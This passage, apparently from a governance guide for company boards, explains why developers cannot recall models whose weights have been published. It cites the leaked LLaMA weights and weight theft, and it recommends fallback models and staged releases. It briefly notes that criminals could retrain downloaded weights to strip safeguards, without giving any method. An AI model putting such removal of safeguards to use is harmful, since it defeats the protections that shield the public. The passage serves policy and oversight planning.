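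The developer also needs something like the lender's fallback. It could keep an earlier model ready to take over, or disable only the dangerous capability. A drill with a few volunteer customers could test whether their agents would still work with the earlier model. The earlier model won't help if it has the same fault, so the directors should know beforehand which customers would suffer most from a complete halt.

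### Why nobody can recall downloaded models

Some developers publish their models' weights, the billions of numbers set during training that determine how a model responds. Anyone with suitable computers can download the weights and run the model without contacting the developer. Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI have released some models this way.

The developer can't switch off downloaded copies of its model because they run without its computers, its permission or even an internet connection. It can take down its own download page, ask other sites to do the same and end the licence. A careful company might then delete its copy, but a criminal would keep it and could train it further to remove its safeguards. If the developer later found a dangerous flaw, it could publish a corrected version but couldn't make anyone install it. A government order under the proposed AI Kill Switch Act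 would have the same limits.

A developer has little control over a model once its weights spread. In 2023, Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, but within about a week somebody had posted them online for anyone to download. Meta asked websites to remove them, but copies continued to circulate. *Frontier AI regulation* (2023), which OpenAI published that July, named the difficulty of stopping a model's capabilities from spreading as one of the main problems for regulators. Hosted models carry the same risk if someone steals the weights, so a developer's ability to stop a model depends partly on protecting its weights.

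The same permanence can help a deployer. If the lender ran its agent on downloaded weights, no supplier or government could suddenly withdraw the model, and the lender could still stop its own copy by blocking the agent's account.

A developer can't take back a model's weights once it has published them, so the board committee should approve their release separately from the launch of a hosted product. It could require the company to host the model for six months first and publish the weights only if nothing serious goes wrong. Six months of use might not reveal a rare danger, and people who can change the weights may find abilities that nobody saw in the hosted version. Before the directors vote, evaluators should therefore remove the safeguards from a copy of the model and test it.
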